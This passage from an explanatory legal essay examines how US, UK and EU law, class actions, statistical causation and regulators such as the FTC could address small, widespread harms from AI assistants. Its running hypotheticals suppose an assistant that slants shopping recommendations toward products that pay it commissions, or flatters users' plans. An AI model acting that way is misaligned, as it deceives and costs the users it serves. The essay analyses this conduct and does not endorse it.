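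The ruling covers only federal courts. State courts set their own rules on standing, and Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his dissent that they might become the only place to bring some of these cases. But state consumer laws often have their own injury requirements. California's unfair competition law, for example, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property.

### When a small risk is enough

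The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had earlier been more receptive to small risks. Its decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned a government rule that allowed continued production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The environmental group's expert predicted more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer. The agency estimated one person's lifetime risk of such a cancer at about 1 in 129,000, and an industry group estimated it at about 1 in 200,000.

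The D.C. Circuit had first dismissed the case because it considered the annual risk trivial. It changed its mind after the agency's own expert explained that it made more sense to express the risk over a lifetime. The group had nearly half a million members, so the expected number who would develop cancer because of the rule was two to four. That was enough for standing, although the court expressed no opinion on whether courts should use numbers in this way. The group then lost because the international decisions it wanted to enforce were not binding law.

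This decision can be reconciled with TransUnion because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. The environmental group wanted to stop a future harm, and an association needs only one member with standing. The TransUnion class sought damages for past conduct. Kavanaugh accepted that someone who faces an imminent and substantial risk of harm can ask a court to prevent it, but he required more than the risk alone for damages.

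*Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) weakens the 2006 methyl bromide decision as a precedent. In *Summers*, the Supreme Court held that an organisation does not have standing merely because some of its many members are statistically likely to be affected. It must identify a member who would be harmed. The methyl bromide decision may still hold, since the rule in that case raised every member's risk, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on it.

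Even the generous approach might not allow a suit over the medicine advice. Suppose a consumer group has 500,000 members who all followed the advice. At one injury per million people, the expected number of injuries in the group is 0.5, compared with two to four cancers in the methyl bromide case.

### How Britain and the EU handle the same claims

The UK has no general equivalent of the American class action for damages, and two Supreme Court cases show how much depends on the type of law involved. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked without consent in 2011 and 2012. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. To avoid examining each user's history, he claimed only for the loss of control over their data, which all of them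 shared.

The court unanimously rejected the claim because the data protection law then in force required proof that a breach had caused financial loss or distress. Lord Leggatt also explained that a uniform claim fails if it relies only on facts true of every user, because those facts describe the least affected person in the class, who might be owed no damages. A claim on behalf of everyone who used an AI assistant in a given year would have the same problem, since some of them asked it one question and ignored the answer.

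Like Posner, Leggatt suggested splitting the case into a first stage to decide whether Google had broken the law and later individual claims for damages. Lloyd had not proposed this, because the first stage would have produced no money to pay for the lawsuit and the individual claims were too small to be worth pursuing. Somebody has to finance the first stage of such a case, and American class action lawyers do so because they expect a share of the settlement.

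*Merricks v Mastercard* was a competition case, a type for which Parliament had written special rules. Walter Merricks represented about 46 million people who had shopped in the UK between 1992 and 2008. Mastercard had charged unlawful fees on cross-border card payments, and Merricks argued that these had pushed up domestic fees, which shops passed on to every customer through higher prices. He initially claimed about £14 billion, or roughly £300 per person. A specialist tribunal refused to let the case proceed, partly because the data on how much shops had passed on were incomplete. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that incomplete data did not justify the refusal. Courts routinely make the best estimate they can of a single claimant's loss, and the law let the tribunal award one sum to the whole class without calculating each person's loss.

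The tribunal later found that the unlawful cross-border fees had not caused the domestic ones, which removed most of the case's value. In 2025 it approved a settlement of £200 million, which is 1.4% of the £14 billion originally claimed, or a little over £4 per class member. The original claim was a badly misleading measure of the harm, although the settlement doesn't measure it either.

British kettle buyers could use the Merricks rules only if they could present the slant as a breach of competition law, such as abuse of a dominant position. If the advice were merely misleading, they would face the same problems that defeated the claim in Lloyd.

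The EU relies more on organisations than on individual victims to bring cases. Its Representative Actions Directive, which member states had to apply from June 2023, lets approved bodies such as consumer associations sue companies for breaking listed EU laws. The AI Act is now on that list. An association that wants a court to stop an unlawful practice does not have to prove that any consumer lost money. This avoids much of the difficulty in TransUnion, at least in cases that aim to prevent future harm. For compensation, each country decides whether consumers must sign up or are included automatically.

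Consumers in Germany must register to join a collective action. German lawyers call small losses spread across many people *Streuschäden*, or scattered losses. Registering is free, but someone who lost €4 may still not bother, and someone unaware of the loss will not know to register.

German unfair competition law allows profits to be confiscated when losses are scattered. An association can sue a business that knowingly broke the rules and profited at the expense of many customers. If the association wins, the money goes to the federal treasury, so nobody has to find the victims or calculate what each one lost. Associations have rarely used this remedy, which is unsurprising since they risk paying the costs of a failed lawsuit and keep none of the confiscated profits.

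The profit can also be very different from the harm. If kettle makers paid the AI company a $1 commission on each of the 10 million extra sales, the company would have to hand over $10 million for a $40 million loss. If the slant was an accident of training and earned the company nothing, it would have nothing to hand over.

### Contracts that forbid class actions

An American user may be unable to join a class action even with a strong case. Many consumer contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator and require each customer to bring their claim alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had advertised a free phone and then charged them $30.22 in sales tax on it. California's courts had treated most class action bans in such contracts as unfair, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode the California rule. The Court noted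 that AT&T's contract promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more in arbitration than the company had offered, which gave customers who knew they had a claim an incentive to pursue it.

*American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013) involved a larger loss and a more expensive case. Merchants accused American Express of using its market power to impose excessive fees. Proving this would have required an economic study costing several hundred thousand dollars, possibly more than $1 million, while the most a single merchant could recover was $38,549. The Court still enforced the contract's class-action waiver. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the merchants kept the right to pursue their claims, even if doing so was not worth the expense. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that this right did not protect merchants if none of them could afford to use it.

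The second decision matters more for AI, because the cost of proving that an assistant is slanted hardly depends on the number of people suing. Someone has to run thousands of test questions or obtain the company's logs, and hire an expert to interpret the results. If this costs $500,000, it comes to five cents each for 10 million kettle buyers suing together, but a single buyer in arbitration would have to spend the whole amount to recover $4.

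In 2025, AI companies set different rules for disputes in their terms for American consumers. OpenAI required individual arbitration and barred class actions, though new users had 30 days to opt out. Microsoft's consumer agreement, which covers its Copilot assistant, had a similar restriction. Google's general terms and Anthropic's consumer terms sent disputes to courts in California. Two people who received the same bad advice from different assistants could therefore have had different legal options. Companies can change these terms at short notice, so a user's options also depend on which version they accepted.

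Lawyers can put pressure on companies that require arbitration by filing thousands of individual claims at once, because the company has to pay a fee for each. When more than 5,000 DoorDash couriers did this, DoorDash faced roughly $10 million in fees and tried to avoid the arbitration its own contract required. In 2020, a federal judge refused to let it do so. The couriers knew how DoorDash had treated them, but a law firm cannot sign up thousands of kettle buyers who are happy with their purchase and so have no complaint to bring.

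### What people have sued AI companies over

Several consumer class actions over AI products avoid these difficulties by challenging advertising or prices rather than the assistant's answers. In March 2025, iPhone buyers sued Apple, saying they had overpaid because it advertised AI improvements to its Siri assistant that were not available when they bought their phones. That October, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that its exclusive deal to supply OpenAI with computing power had inflated subscription prices. Advertisements and subscription prices are public and much the same for everyone, so a common injury is far easier to plead than it would be for private answers.

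Privacy cases have a different advantage, because California's wiretapping law allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called customer service at companies such as Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's AI software had monitored the calls. A federal judge let the case proceed in February 2025, reasoning that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. Users of the transcription service Otter brought a similar class action that August. Plaintiffs in these cases still need a concrete injury to sue in federal court. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, later that August, the Ninth Circuit relied on TransUnion to dismiss a proposed class action by a woman whose clicks on a pet supply website had been recorded, because the recording had revealed nothing embarrassing or private.

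A court has also applied TransUnion to a company that makes language models. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI, alleging that it had stripped copyright information from their articles before using them for training. In November 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed the case for lack of standing. The publishers had not shown that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles without the copyright information, and the judge thought it unlikely to do so. The training data was, in effect, like the letter kept in a desk drawer, because it had not been shown to reach a reader. A user who has read a model's answer is in a different position, but still has to show that the answer did some harm.

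The best-known class certified against an AI company consists of copyright owners rather than users. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge certified a class of people and companies whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. Copyright law sets damages per work, so the owners did not have to prove what each download had cost them. The libraries' catalogues also made it possible to list the books. Users misled by an assistant would have no fixed sum for each bad answer and no public list of the answers.

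Lawsuits over deaths and serious injuries face few of these obstacles. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI that August. A death is clearly an injury, and a single death is a large enough loss to justify a lawyer's time without a class. The families also had a reason to read the conversations, where they found evidence that a kettle buyer wouldn't think to look for. They still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, which companies contest.

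The number of such lawsuits is therefore almost no guide to how many people have suffered smaller losses. If an assistant's flattery leads a million people to waste a weekend each and contributes to one death, probably only the death will result in a court case.

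## Proving a total in court from statistics

For many harms, researchers can show that a practice hurt thousands of people but cannot identify any of them, whereas a family that sues over a death can name the victim. Courts have struggled with this since railways and factories began injuring people in predictable numbers. Issacharoff's *Assembling Class Actions* traces the problem to an 1897 lecture by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who saw that a business such as a railway could estimate the cost of future accidents and add it to its prices without knowing who would be injured.

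### A known total without known victims

Suppose 10 million people follow an AI assistant's diet advice for a year, and 105,000 of them develop a kidney stone. Without the advice, 100,000 of them, or 1%, would have developed one. The *relative risk*, which is the risk with the advice divided by the risk without it, is 1.05. Proving such a small increase would take an experiment on more than a million people, but assume researchers have done one. If each kidney stone costs the patient $10,000, the 5,000 extra cases add up to $50 million of harm.

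One of the 105,000 patients now sues. In an ordinary American injury case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not (a probability above 50%) caused the injury. Nothing distinguishes the 5,000 extra kidney stones from the rest, so the *probability of causation* for this patient is 5,000 divided by 105,000, or about 4.8%. The probability is the same for every other patient, so they all lose, and the company pays nothing for $50 million of proven harm.

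The general formula uses the number of people exposed (N), their risk without the advice (I) and the relative risk (RR). There are N × I × RR cases with the advice and N × I without it. Dividing the extra cases by all the cases gives:

probability of causation = (N × I × RR − N × I) / (N × I × RR) = (RR − 1) / RR

N and I cancel out. If ten times as many people follow the diet advice, the total harm is ten times larger, but no patient's case is stronger.

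The result exceeds one half only if the relative risk is above 2, so some courts require plaintiffs to show a *doubling of risk*. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

This rule can make a company pay far too little or too much. With a relative risk of 1.9, the diet advice would cause 90,000 extra kidney stones and the company would still owe nothing. In the kettle case, the company could pay too much. Suppose 4 million people who saw the slanted recommendation would have bought the expensive kettle anyway, and the slant added 10 million buyers. The relative risk is 3.5 and the probability of causation is 71%, so any buyer with a receipt could pass the test. If all 14 million buyers recovered $4, the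 company would pay $56 million for $40 million of harm.

Epidemiologists raise a different objection, that the formula doesn't give the probability of causation. Sander Greenland and James Robins explained the problem in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988). The formula counts extra cases, but an exposure can also hasten an illness that would have come anyway. Suppose the diet advice caused 5,000 extra kidney stones and also brought forward 60,000 others by six months, all within the same year. The year still ends with 105,000 cases and the formula still gives 4.8%, but the advice affected 65,000 of those patients, or 62%. An exposure can also prevent cases. If the advice caused 8,000 kidney stones and prevented 3,000, the net increase would still be 5,000, but the true probability of causation would be 7.6%.

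If the studies are sound, the formula gives a minimum probability of causation. A relative risk above 2 is enough to show that causation is more likely than not, but a relative risk below 2 doesn't show the opposite. This matters less for damages, because a kidney stone that arrives six months early harms the patient much less than one that would otherwise never have occurred.

An average can also hide a vulnerable group. All 5,000 extra cases might occur among 100,000 users with a kidney condition, whose risk rises from 1% to 6%. The probability of causation would then be 83% for cases in this group and zero for all others. A lawyer who could identify the group would have 6,000 strong cases, rather than 105,000 that are too weak to win.

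### When courts accept a sample

Even when individual claims are strong, a court may have too many to hear. It could examine a random sample and apply the results to the rest, but American courts have disagreed about whether this is lawful.

The boldest attempt was *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos*, a class action over torture, killings and disappearances under the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos. After an initial check, 9,541 claims remained. A statistician calculated that a random sample of 137 was enough to estimate the share of valid claims to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, and a computer picked the sample. A court-appointed official supervised interviews with these claimants, judged six claims invalid, and worked out the average loss separately for torture, killings and disappearances. For the remaining claims in each group, he subtracted the share that the sample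 suggested were invalid and multiplied the number left by that group's average loss. A jury largely followed his recommendations, and compensation came to more than $760 million.

The Ninth Circuit approved the method in 1996. It reasoned that the Marcos estate had a legitimate interest only in the total it would have to pay, and that hearing nearly 10,000 claims separately would be impractical. Judge Pamela Rymer dissented on this point, arguing that the court should not have certified a class too large for each member to prove causation and damages.

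In *Cimino v. Raymark*, Texas judge Robert Parker faced 2,298 asbestos claims. He sorted them into five groups by disease and held jury trials on damages for 160 of the claims. He planned to give each of the other 2,138 plaintiffs the average award for their disease. His sample was larger than the one in *Hilao* and covered a class a quarter of the size. But the Fifth Circuit rejected the plan in 1998 because Texas law required proof of causation and damages for each person, and the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution gave the defendants the right to have a jury decide both.

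The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). A class of about 1.5 million women accused Wal-Mart of discriminating in pay and promotion. The Ninth Circuit had suggested the Hilao method, in which a court would examine a sample of the women's claims, work out the share that were valid and the average back pay, and use these to calculate a total for the whole class. Justice Antonin Scalia called this "Trial by Formula". He held that Wal-Mart was entitled to defend its decisions about individual employees, for example by showing that it had a lawful reason for not promoting someone. All nine justices agreed on this part of the ruling, although they split five to four on whether the women's claims had enough in common.

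Five years later, the Court allowed a sample in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, although many lawyers thought the earlier decision had ended their use. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time. One expert used 744 videotaped observations to estimate an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. A second expert added these averages to the timesheets of 3,344 workers. The jury awarded about $2.9 million, less than half of what the plaintiffs' experts had calculated.

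Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, asked whether each worker could have relied on the same sample in an individual lawsuit. They could, because the Court had held in 1946 that employees may use reasonable estimates when an employer fails to keep legally required records. The women suing Wal-Mart could not have, because a sample of decisions by managers in other stores would be weak evidence of why one woman missed a promotion.

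A class of kettle buyers might pass Kennedy's test, because each of them could point to the same experiment and the same 71% probability. But some courts refuse to decide a case on probabilities alone. In a 1945 Massachusetts case, a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road, and she lost even though only one company was licensed to run buses on that street. The diet patients would fail Kennedy's test, because 4.8% isn't enough for any of them individually.

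Missing records would probably help users less than they helped Tyson's workers. The law required Tyson to record working time, so the Court would not let it benefit from its failure to do so. An AI company that deletes conversations because users want privacy may not have broken any such duty. A legislature could change this by requiring companies to keep a protected random sample of conversations for a few years, though this would create a privacy risk.

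### Paying by probability

Courts could make the company pay each patient in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, instead of asking whether causation is more likely than not. David Rosenberg proposed this rule, called proportional liability, in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984). Each of the 105,000 kidney stone patients would receive about 4.8% of $10,000, or $476. The company would pay $50 million in total, equal to the harm it caused.

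A claim for $476 is still too small to bring alone, so the courts would also have to combine the claims. They could do this before anyone fell ill. The diet advice raised each user's risk by 0.05 percentage points, and paying each of the 10 million users $5 for that added risk would also come to $50 million. In *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg concludes that deterrence is the strongest reason for such claims, and perhaps the only one. He is probably right, since $5 does almost nothing for someone who later develops a kidney stone. In federal court, such a claim would also face the TransUnion ruling that a risk alone doesn't give a person standing to seek damages.

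California's highest court used a form of proportional payment in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and Sindell could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it had not made the pills. If every victim sued, a company with 20% of the market would pay for about 20% of the harm, roughly what it had caused.

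Market-share liability would not help the kidney stone patients. Sindell still had to show that DES had caused her illness, and the court relaxed only the requirement to show which company made it. A chat history usually shows which company gave the advice, but nobody can tell whether the advice caused the kidney stone. American courts have also rarely extended the Sindell rule to other products.

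Rosenberg went further in *A Sampling-Based System of Civil Liability* (2014), which proposes that courts pick a few claims at random from all those against a company, resolve them in the normal way, and apply the average to the rest, even if the claims are not similar. If two claims sampled from 100 end in payments of $10 and $20, the company pays an average of $15 per claim, or $1,500 in total.

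His argument depends only on what the company expects to pay before it knows which claims the court will pick. In one of his examples, a firm faces a $100 claim over its car and a $300 claim over its truck. Two separate trials would cost it $400. If the court instead tries one claim at random and doubles the result, the firm pays either $200 or $600, which averages $400. Suppose the firm could have spent $150 on safety, and both losses would have been twice as large without it. With separate trials, the firm expects to pay $550 in total if it buys the safety measures and $800 if it doesn't, so it buys them. Its expected costs are the same under random sampling, so it makes the same choice, and the court holds one trial instead of two.

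The reasoning works less well for rare, serious injuries. In the earlier example, careless medicine advice injured ten people out of 10 million, at $4 million each. If a court treated every user as a claimant and sampled 1,000 of them, it would have a 99.9% chance of finding no injury, and the company would pay nothing. If the court did find an injury, it would almost certainly find only one, and the company would owe $40 billion. The expected payment is the correct $40 million, but few companies could pay $40 billion, and a company that would go bankrupt before paying it all has less reason to be careful. A sample of 1,000 would work well for the kettles, where everyone who was misled lost about $4.

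### Whether averaging is fair

Proportional payment gives most of the money to people the advice didn't harm. In the kidney stone case, about 95% of it would go to the 100,000 patients who would have fallen ill anyway, while the 5,000 harmed by the advice would each get $476 for a $10,000 loss. Random sampling also misallocates money, because someone with a serious injury receives the same average as someone with a trivial one.

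A related objection is that people have a right to their own day in court, where they can control their claim and tell their story. As Rosenberg notes, the Fifth Circuit invoked due process in 1990 when it refused to allow causation and damages to be averaged across a class of asbestos plaintiffs.

Rosenberg replies that people already give up their day in court whenever they settle, and often agree to do so in contracts. He argues that a rational person who did not yet know whether they would be hurt would choose the system that prevents more injuries and wastes less on lawyers. He discloses that he has worked as a lawyer and expert witness in many mass injury cases. In the 2014 proposal, nobody could opt out, and the damages would generally go to a national insurance programme such as Social Security instead of to particular victims, which avoids paying the wrong ones.

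Robert Bone, a law professor whose work Rosenberg cites, accepts that sampling pays some victims too much and others too little, but defends it as a fair way to share scarce court time. If most plaintiffs would otherwise wait many years for a trial, giving each an average payment now may treat them more equally.

These replies are much more convincing for kettles than for cancer. A person dying of mesothelioma has good reason to want a jury to hear their own case, and a rule they might have chosen 30 years earlier is little comfort. Hardly anyone who lost $4 needs their own hearing. The defendant's objection is also weaker if the sample is good, because the company then pays only for the harm it caused. But under current law, a judge persuaded by this would still have to explain why Wal-Mart does not bar the use of a sample.

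### A court-ordered sample of ChatGPT conversations

All of these methods need evidence about what the company did, and for AI assistants most of that evidence is in private conversations. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they have obtained a large sample of these conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

The publishers first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI had kept, then accepted its offer of 20 million. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, in October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in November and ordered it to produce all 20 million. She reasoned that even conversations without copied text were relevant to OpenAI's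 defence that its use of the articles was fair. Those conversations also matter for measurement, because the rate of copying can't be calculated from the copies alone.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the disclosure was wildly out of proportion to the needs of the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found the privacy protections adequate because the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a confidentiality order covered the data. He also distinguished the conversations from secret wiretaps, because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers can search the conversations but cannot copy or print unrelated ones.

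The sample has gaps that would matter in a study of harm. It covers December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill explains that it also leaves out business accounts, deleted conversations and temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history. People might well use temporary chats for the medical or emotional questions where bad advice does the most damage.

Removing personal details was also difficult. OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions. Wang estimated that this was over 1,000 per conversation and called the version "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March, Wang ordered it to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, again without identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that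 these conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. OpenAI presents this as proof that copying is extremely rare. It is rare for any one user, but at the same rate, 10 billion conversations would contain 12,000 copies.

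The two sides disagree about whether the sample is representative. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and replacing about 10% of those selected for the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals. They argue that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI answered in August that the plaintiffs were mischaracterising events and objecting to routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

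Copies are so rare that replacing 10% of the sample could greatly change how many are found. If, for example, the 2 million missing conversations contained copies at ten times the rate of the others, the original sample would have had about 46 copies instead of 24. Nobody has shown that the missing conversations were so different.

In September, the publishers asked Stein for a ruling without a trial, but on copying in chatbot answers they pressed their claims only against Microsoft (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). Their brief argued that the same question about OpenAI was not ready to be decided until the court had dealt with the July motion. As of mid-November, Stein had not yet considered the larger question of whether training on the articles was fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

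The order shows that an American court can make an AI company hand over millions of private conversations, including those of people with no connection to the lawsuit. Such a sample would be harder for kettle buyers to use than for the publishers, who could search it for their own sentences. To find slanted advice, the buyers would have to judge each recommendation against the products available that day. Because OpenAI removed the details that identify users, nobody could match a conversation to a receipt to find out whether the person bought the kettle.

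## Regulators that can act without an injured plaintiff

A government agency doesn't have to show which shoppers lost money because of a slanted assistant, so it can act without matching conversations to purchases. In Shavell's model, this is the main advantage of regulation when victims rarely sue. The agency still has to show that the harm is large enough to justify stepping in, and laws differ widely on how large it must be.

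### The FTC's test for unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 1980 letter to two senators, its five commissioners said a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this definition into law in 1994.

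The commissioners ruled out trivial and speculative harms, but they added in a footnote that a minor loss can qualify as substantial when many consumers bear it, and that a significant risk of concrete harm can qualify too. A $4 loss may therefore count as substantial if enough people suffer it. Together, the two criteria cover the kettle case and the medicine case.

The FTC has applied the second criterion to a very small risk. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, describes its case against International Harvester, which had not warned farmers that fuel could spurt from its tractors and explode. The accident rate was below one in 100,000, but the FTC still found the failure to warn unfair because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost almost nothing, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger.

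The second test is whether the practice does net harm. A company could argue that its assistant saves shoppers more than the slant costs them, or that commissions from kettle makers pay for a free service. The commissioners also consider the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. In the kettle example, a $2 million fix would prevent $40 million of overpayment, so the company would need evidence of a large benefit from the slant itself.

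The third test, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, looks harder to pass because shoppers can compare kettles themselves. Beales argues that if consumers could have chosen differently and did not, the FTC should respect their choice. But a shopper who has no reason to suspect a slant has not chosen to accept it. The commissioners also recognised that people could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product or by suing afterwards, and that both may be too expensive to be practical for an individual.

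Some AI harms fall outside the test however many people they affect. Emotional distress ordinarily doesn't count, so a user whose business plan an assistant overpraised could cite the money they spent on the plan but probably not their disappointment. A slightly wrong account of how votes are counted would also fit the test poorly, because it doesn't cost the reader any money.

If the assistant had falsely told shoppers that the expensive kettle was better, the FTC could call the practice deceptive instead. Beales explains that the agency doesn't weigh benefits in a deception case, because it assumes false claims rarely have any.

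The requirement to weigh costs and benefits grew out of a political dispute. In the 1970s, the FTC tried to ban all advertising aimed at children on the grounds that it was immoral. This and similar proposals angered Congress so much that it withheld the agency's funding, which closed it for several days. So although the FTC can act against a diffuse AI harm without an injured plaintiff, it needs a defensible estimate of the total harm.

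### Orkin's termite contracts

The FTC had unusually good figures in its best-known case about small losses. Between 1966 and 1975, the pest control company Orkin sold contracts that protected a building against termites for its lifetime, as long as the owner paid a fixed annual fee. The fees in the contracts the court quoted ranged from $15 to $37. In 1980, Orkin's president wrote a memo on the pros and cons of raising them. The only advantage he listed was extra income of $2,286,614. He weighed this against possible lawsuits, objections from state regulators, and the risk that long-serving employees would feel the company was breaking its word.

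Orkin went ahead and notified about 207,000 customers that their fee would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was higher. By the end of 1984, the increases had brought in $7,515,674.

Beales puts the cost to each customer at about $7 a year, which roughly matches spreading the total over all 207,000 customers. But more than 42,000 of them had cancelled, and Orkin had reversed the increase for another 21,500. If the remaining 143,000 or so had paid the whole amount, each would have paid about $12 a year. The true average is probably between the two, because some customers paid the higher fee for a while before they cancelled.

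An appeals court upheld the FTC's decision in *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, where Judge Clark (1988) agreed that a small annual loss to each customer can still be substantial. Orkin had argued that it relied in good faith on its lawyers' advice. Clark considered this irrelevant because the law's purpose is to protect the public rather than to punish. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend a slanted assistant by showing that the slant was an accident of training.

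The harm in the Orkin case was much easier to measure than the harm from the kettles would be. Orkin's accounts recorded each customer's old and new fees, and a customer who paid the increase lost the difference. The FTC therefore didn't have to estimate prevalence or the chance that the practice changed what happened. Customers could also see the increase on their bills, and many complained, as did officials in 17 states. Orkin decided case by case whether to make an exception, so customers who didn't complain kept paying the higher fee.

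The remedy was weak because the FTC's order required Orkin only to undo the increases and stop overcharging, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (1988). To recover the $7 million, the FTC would have had to bring a separate lawsuit and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC later used a different legal route to get money back for consumers, but the Supreme Court ruled it out in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). An AI company that expects to keep its past gains has little financial reason to look for a slant in its outputs before the FTC does.

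### Penalties for each violation

Many state consumer laws are tougher. They let a state collect a *civil penalty*, which is a payment to the government that doesn't depend on anyone's loss. The calculation replaces proof of each loss with a count:

penalty = number of violations × amount per violation

Somebody has to decide what counts as one violation. In 2026, New Mexico won two cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under the same consumer law, with a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The first jury counted 75,000 violations and the second counted almost 44 million.

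The first case concerned dangers to children on Meta's platforms. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) reports that the state's lawyer suggested the jury could either count all 208,700 teenage users under each of two legal claims, for about $2 billion, or use the state's estimate that 21% of them had experienced harm, for $1.3 billion. The second figure is puzzling, because 21% of those users at $10,000 each comes to only about $438 million. Meta's lawyer objected that no expert had testified to support the numbers.

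The jury used neither method. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the jury instruction. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. This question is counterfactual, much like the third of the four factors. The jury's answer was 75,000, about 36% of the state's figure for teenage users, and was presumably an estimate because it is such a round number. At $5,000 each, the penalty was $375 million.

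In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. He reduced the state's proposal partly because other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm. Fortune (2026) compares the combined $942 million with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and notes that the shares fell by less than half a percent after the ruling.

The second case began in 2021 and concerned what Meta had told the public about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. In September 2026, jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading. To count violations, they multiplied these statements by the potential audience in New Mexico (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). Hendricks (2026) reports a total of 43,899,720 violations in *Potential $219 billion penalty*. More than 18.1 million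 of them came from Meta's promises after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested Facebook users' data.

At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was about $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that on 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that state law justified the maximum, then cut it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. Meta is expected to appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thinks an appeal could take three or four years, during which the debt grows by 15% a year. Mathew postponed deciding whether to appoint an independent monitor.

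None of the penalty goes to Facebook users, although they can still bring their own claims. The state constitution reserves the money for school construction and other public building projects.

### Whether such a count means anything

The jury in the privacy case counted an average of about 1.7 million violations per statement, more than the 1.4 million people in New Mexico who actively used Facebook in 2020. The state had 2.1 million residents that year, so the total works out to about 21 violations per resident. Peter Ormerod, a law professor quoted by Knauth and Novak Jones, thinks the count is most vulnerable on appeal because the state did not prove that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman, another law professor, complains of duplicate counting and asks how many times one company can deceive the same person.

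Meta's settlement with other states makes the penalty look even more arbitrary. Hendricks reports that Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories. New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, won more than 50 times as much.

The penalty can reasonably be defended. The legislature chose to penalise each wilful violation, and Daryl Lim, also a law professor, points out that a penalty's size alone does not make it unlawful. The count set only an upper limit, and Mathew imposed a penalty almost nine-tenths below it. He relied on evidence of serious misconduct. For example, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but did so for just two apps out of thousands. And if companies can usually expect to escape punishment, the multiplier principle supports a penalty well above the harm.

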